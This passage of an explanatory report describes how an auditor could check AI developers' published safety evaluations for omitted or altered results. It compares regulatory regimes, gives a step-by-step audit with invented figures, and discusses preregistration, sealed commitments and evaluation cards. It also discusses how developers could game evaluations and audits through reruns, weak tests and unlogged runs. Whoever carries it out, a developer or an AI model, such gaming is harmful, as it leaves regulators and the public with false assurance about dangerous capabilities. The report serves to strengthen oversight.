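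The known cases aren't a random sample, so they can't substitute for a complete list. Researchers looked into the Arena because they suspected a problem, which would make selective reporting seem more common than it is. METR saw Anthropic's private report because Anthropic agreed to show it, and companies that agree may be more open than others, which would make selective reporting seem less common than it is. Developers do sometimes report selectively, but this evidence doesn't show how often.

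## How to audit published AI evaluations by the same method

To measure how often AI developers omit or alter results, an auditor would need something like the FDA's file on a drug. Turner and colleagues' comparison depended on five features of that file: it listed the trials before anyone knew their results, each trial's protocol specified a primary outcome, the FDA had the raw data, its staff judged every trial, and the public could read the review.

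Governments have begun to collect records on AI models too. As of December 2026, the main rules are the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, and a US executive order on early access to models. None provides all five features.

### What governments receive and what outsiders can see

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to the most advanced ones. The law presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), those who sign it must send a "Safety and Security Model Report" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, before they put a model on the market. This report is separate from the model reports developers publish.

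The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires developers to write down how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to confirm this framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. The framework serves some of the purposes of a trial protocol, but a developer may already have run many tests before confirming it. During training, developers also run lighter tests that don't have to meet the code's detailed requirements for evaluations.

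Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, access models and recall them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so it could probably ask for a complete log of a developer's tests. But the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what developers send under the safety chapter, so outside researchers can't count on seeing the full file.

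California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside parties (Goodwin, 2025). They can do this in a system card, and must publish by the time they deploy the model (Fisher Phillips).

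Other records go only to the state. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, through a channel the statute text on Counsel Stack describes as confidential. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office, usually within 15 days. State officials may share those reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The office must begin publishing anonymized annual reports by 1 January 2027.

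The federal arrangement comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order describes this as voluntary and rules out using it as authority for a licensing requirement. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for publishing them.

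| | FDA file on an approved drug | EU | California | US executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of studies before results | Yes, for US trials meant to support approval | No | No | No |
| Outcome chosen in advance | In each protocol | Risk criteria, at least two weeks before release | General methods in a published framework | Classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Raw data | Company submits them | Commission can request information and access | Summaries only | Government can test the model |
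| Official verdict on each study | Yes | No | No | No, only on whether a model is covered |
| Public access | Most reviews since 1997 | Full file confidential | Developer's own summary | None required |

The European Commission can probably get the fullest record but has to keep it confidential. California makes developers publish their own summary, but that is the document that needs checking. The US government's tests could show that a model is more dangerous than its developer claimed, but not which results the developer had left out. For now, an outside auditor who wants the log needs the developer's consent, as METR did for its reviews of Anthropic.

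### Matching the log to the model report

With access to the log, an auditor could follow much the same steps as the 2008 team:

1. **Get the log.** It should cover every run of every evaluation, including runs that crashed or that staff stopped early, with the date, model version, settings and score. The auditor should check it against records that the evaluation team doesn't control, such as bills for computing time.
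2. **Group the runs into tests.** Ten runs of one biology quiz on one model are a single test if the plan called for ten runs. The auditor also has to decide at this stage which versions of the model count.
3. **Judge each test.** The developer's plan should give the main outcome and the score that would be worrying. If there is no plan, the auditor needs a mechanical rule, such as averaging all completed runs with the model's safeguards switched off, and should write it down before opening the model report.
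4. **Look for each test in the report.** The name of the test, the model version, the number of questions and the settings should all match. If a test seems to be missing, the auditor should ask the developer in writing where the result appeared.
5. **Classify the reporting.** A test is faithfully reported if the report gives the planned result and a conclusion that agrees with it. It is altered if the report gives a different result or a contradictory conclusion, and absent if the report has no result for it. Tests that appear only as part of a combined score need a separate count, because pooled articles hid many negative drug trials.
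6. **Compare the groups.** The main question is whether worrying results were more likely to be altered or absent than reassuring ones.

Two people should do the classification independently. Ideally, neither of them should know the verdicts from step 3 when they first read the report.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer runs 40 tests of whether a model can carry out parts of a cyberattack. Its plan treats a success rate of 35% or more as worrying. In the log, 24 tests are reassuring, with an average success rate of 20%, and 16 are worrying, with an average of 50%. The auditor then reads the model report:

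| Verdict from the log | Tests | Faithful | Altered | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 24 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Worrying | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 25 | 5 | 10 |

The five altered tests all look reassuring in the report. As a result, 26 of the 30 tests in the report (87%) look reassuring, compared with 24 of the 40 in the log (60%). The developer reported 88% of the reassuring tests faithfully but only 25% of the worrying ones. If the results had not influenced the reporting, a gap at least this large in the developer's favour would arise about once in 10,000 times.

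That calculation treats the 40 reporting decisions as independent, but one team probably made them together, just as one company decided what to do with all of vilazodone's failed trials. The audit would be strong evidence about this model report but weak evidence about how the developer reports in general.

The auditor can also average the success rates in the three ways that Turner and colleagues averaged effect sizes. Suppose the five altered tests have an average of 50% in the log but 20% in the report:

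- All 40 tests, using the log's figures, average 32%.
- The 30 reported tests, using the log's figures, average 29%.
- The same 30 tests, using the report's figures, average 24%.

The report makes the model look less capable by 8 percentage points, of which 3 come from missing tests and 5 from altered ones.

The altered figures can still be accurate. Suppose the evaluators planned to give the model three attempts at each task but reported the success rate for one. A model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts about 49% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Both rates are accurate, but the higher one is a better measure of the danger because an attacker can usually try more than once.

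An average can also hide a dangerous result. A model that fails 39 of 40 tests is still dangerous if the one it passes is shutting down a power grid. The auditor should also check whether the most worrying result in the log appears in the report.

The result could also depend on which model versions the auditor counts. If five of the seven worrying tests missing from the report were run on an early version that the developer later discarded, there may be a good reason to leave them out. Without them, 24 of the log's 35 tests (69%) would be reassuring, and the gap between the log and the report would shrink from 27 points to 18. The auditor therefore has to decide in step 2 which versions to count, before seeing which choice helps the developer.

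### What an auditor can do without the log

An auditor who can't get the log can still look for tests that appear in a developer's earlier model reports but not in the latest one. The auditor can also compare the developer's scores with outside results on the same tests.

Outside results are scarce, though. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When more than one organisation had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

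Those differences aren't evidence that anyone picked favourable results, because the organisations may have used different settings. Usually nobody can check whether they did. For 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries included 17% of them on average.

This approach can find some omissions but can't establish how many there are, because a private test that a developer ran and never mentioned won't appear in either source.

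### Registering evaluations in advance

Registration would give auditors a list of planned tests, written before the results were known. The most detailed proposal is *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, who complain that recent system cards include very little about whether developers also tested the model on benchmarks they didn't report. Under their protocol, evaluators write down their goals, methods and planned analysis, then submit the plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data. The plan can be public or private. Evaluators may depart from it, but they must explain how and why in their final report.

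A dishonest evaluator could run the test first and register it afterwards. Carro and colleagues think public registration would discourage this, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan that someone who has already finished the test can't easily make. This deterrent only works if someone reviews the plan. An AI test would also be much easier to rerun to satisfy a reviewer than a drug trial.

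*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a neater solution for outside researchers. The study tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered a fixed protocol on 25 March 2026. The main test was on the first eligible model released after that date, Grok 4.20. Researchers can't pick the method that gives the answer they want on a model they can't yet test. Developers have their own models long before release, so they would have to register their tests before training ends.

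Few people seem to register AI evaluations. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes the practice as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". In Reuel and colleagues' database, the field for a link to a registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This probably overstates the problem, because the field is new, the team's sources weren't built to record such plans, and Carro and colleagues mention that the UK AI Security Institute has reported registering its own evaluations.

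Registration also has to be required for something developers want, as it was for drug companies that wanted to publish in good journals. A comparable rule for AI would let a developer cite a test as evidence of safety only if it had registered the test in advance. Without such a rule, a developer could register a few tests that it expects to go well and run the rest unregistered.

### Sealed commitments

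Developers may not want competitors to read their test plans, and a public plan could also help someone train a model to pass. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines it, the developer puts a message m and a random number ρ into a function and publishes the output:

com = Commit(m; ρ)

Here m would be the test plan. The output has to be "hiding", so nobody can learn anything about the plan from it, and "binding", so the developer can't later produce a different plan that gives the same output. After the tests, the developer shows an auditor the plan and the random number, and the auditor reruns the function to check that the output matches. Without the random number, a competitor could guess likely plans and test each guess against the output.

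A commitment proves that the plan hasn't changed since the developer sealed it, but not that it was the only plan. A developer could seal 20 plans, run all the tests, and open only the plan with the most flattering results. To prevent this, a registry would have to number each developer's commitments publicly and require the developer to open all of them, at least to an auditor. A commitment also can't prove that the developer sealed the plan before running the tests.

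The same method can tie a developer to a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit and might then switch models. In the paper's workflow, the company sees the audit data before committing to a model, so it could tailor the model to the audit. Preventing this requires the company to commit before it sees the data, as well as sound cryptography.

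According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), special hardware could prove that a developer ran particular automated tests at regular intervals during training. An auditor would then know that those results exist and could ask for any that were missing. To show that a log of tests was complete, the hardware would have to cover every computer on which the developer might run other tests.

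These are mostly proposals. A funding request on Manifund for a tool that makes such commitments checkable describes adoption as close to zero. The applicant has an interest in the problem, because the money would go toward fixing it, but no obvious reason to understate adoption of similar tools.

### Evaluation cards

An evaluation card is a standard form for reporting tests. Its main benefit is that it exposes gaps a reader might not notice in an ordinary model report. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The card has scores for mathematics, coding and reasoning, but the rows for safety tests and outside risk assessments read "N.A".

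Blank rows in a table can't reveal tests that the table doesn't list. To address this, Reuel and colleagues' longer checklist includes questions about whether the developer ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, how the report deals with the risk of selective reporting, and whether there is a sealed commitment to a private plan.

The team's automated cards can't answer these questions, though they are the right ones to ask, because the software fills in the cards from published sources, where unreported tests don't appear. Only the developer can answer them, so the answers need to be signed by someone who would face consequences for a false one. A signed statement such as "we ran 40 tests and report 30 of them" would be a big improvement, because an auditor or whistleblower could prove it wrong.

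Developers can also fill in forms without disclosing anything useful. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Almost all had a model card and 75% had some safety information, but the safety information was often a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no description of any test.

### Where AI tests differ from drug trials

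Because tests are easy to repeat, a developer that doesn't like a result can rerun the test until it gets a better one. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a test. If the developer runs the test five times and the errors are independent, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least once.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for checking discoveries by AI research agents, has a remedy that would also work here, which is to count every audit that starts against a fixed error budget, even if nobody finishes it. To keep the total risk of wrongly clearing the model at 20% over five attempts, each attempt could have at most a 4% chance of wrongly clearing it.

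Developers also need to test unfinished models constantly, so requiring them to write up every run would be unworkable. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying in advance which tests are for checking progress and which are for the finished model. An auditor could then insist on full results for the final tests and accept a count and a range of scores for the others.

**AI evaluations have few agreed outcome measures.** Most antidepressant trials used the Hamilton scale, while AI developers can score the same answers in many ways. *Safety Under Scaffolding* studied scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It found that the choice of scoring method could create or even reverse an apparent effect on safety. To test this, it recalculated its results under 18 combinations of reasonable choices, and under 384 in a separate exploratory analysis. An auditor with the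 raw answers could do the same. If the published figure is near the most reassuring end of the range, the developer should have to explain the choice.

**A reassuring result may come from a weak test.** A weak test for dangerous abilities helps the developer by making the model look safe, whereas a small or careless drug trial usually hurts the company by making the drug look ineffective. Side effects are a better comparison than benefits, because small drug trials also tend to miss rare harms.

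If testers make 300 attempts to get harmful instructions from a model and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 10,000 successes in a million similar attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that testers register the kinds of harm they will look for and the lowest rate they could detect, then claim only what the test supports. Here they could claim that the rate is probably below 1%, but not that the model is safe. Even the claim about the rate assumes that the testers' attempts resemble those of real attackers.

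A developer that runs 40 weak tests and reports all of them accurately would get a perfect score in an audit of reporting, so the auditor also has to judge whether the tests were any good.

**Some results are dangerous to publish.** A detailed account of how a model helped to make a pathogen could help someone make one. Developers can show such details to a third party instead, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. The auditor's table of which tests were reported faithfully, altered or left out contains no such details, so it could nearly always be public.

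### Cost, secrecy, gaming and staff

Registration takes time, and developers work to tight schedules. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists said registering studies could cause stress and lengthen projects, though they recommended it overall. But Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has said registration speeds up its work. Keeping the log should take little effort, because software can record each run automatically.

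The audit needn't cover every test. If a developer altered or omitted 10% of its results, a random sample of 30 tests would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. That is enough to catch a widespread problem, but not to measure it precisely or to reliably find a lone hidden result.

A company can show secret material to outsiders in confidence, as Byrne told Anthropic about METR's report. New methods may also let outsiders test a model without either side revealing its secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system that hides the questions from the developer and the model's parameters from the evaluator. In its first live use, the system ran a private safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private questions. Such testing produces new results that the developer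 can't have selected, but it doesn't show what the developer found in its own tests.

Developers could game an audit by calling unwelcome tests "exploratory" or running them outside the logging system. Comparing the log with computing records would catch some of this. Whistleblowers might reveal more, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter recommended a dedicated channel for them at the AI Office.

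More worryingly, developers might run fewer tests, because a test they never run can't produce a bad result. Counting omissions would make this worse unless regulators also set a minimum for testing. The EU code partly does this by requiring a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Auditors could also count the lack of an obvious test as an omission.

Regulators may not have enough staff for any of this work. In July 2025 the same experts wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would face the strictest rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. In the 2008 comparison, a small outside team did the work once it had the reviews. This suggests that a regulator could save staff time by releasing even a redacted list of tests and verdicts and leaving much of the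 matching to others.

### What to ask about a safety case

Some developers present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case is even more exposed to selective reporting than an ordinary model report, because its authors choose evidence to support a conclusion. An auditor should ask about the evidence that isn't there:

- Which other tests bear on this claim, and what did they find? The answer should include tests by outside evaluators and tests of earlier versions.
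- How many prompts, settings and model versions did the team try before it got this number? *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journal reviewers ask much the same thing, and also whether the team added its robustness checks after seeing the results.
- What result would have changed the conclusion, and when did the team write that down?
- How often could the model fail without this test detecting it?
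- Is the model that the team tested the same as the one it will release, with the same tools and safeguards?
- Did anyone involved disagree with the interpretation? McCaslin and colleagues want model reports to describe notable disagreements.
- What has the developer withheld, and which independent person has seen it?

If the developer can't or won't answer some of these questions, the auditor can check whether the argument would still hold if all the missing results were bad. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a safety case cites 20 tests, 18 of them reassuring, and the log lists five more whose results the auditor can't see. If all five were worrying, the reassuring share would fall from 90% to 72%. The argument would still hold if it needed only 70%, but if it needed 80%, it would be incomplete until the developer produced the five results.
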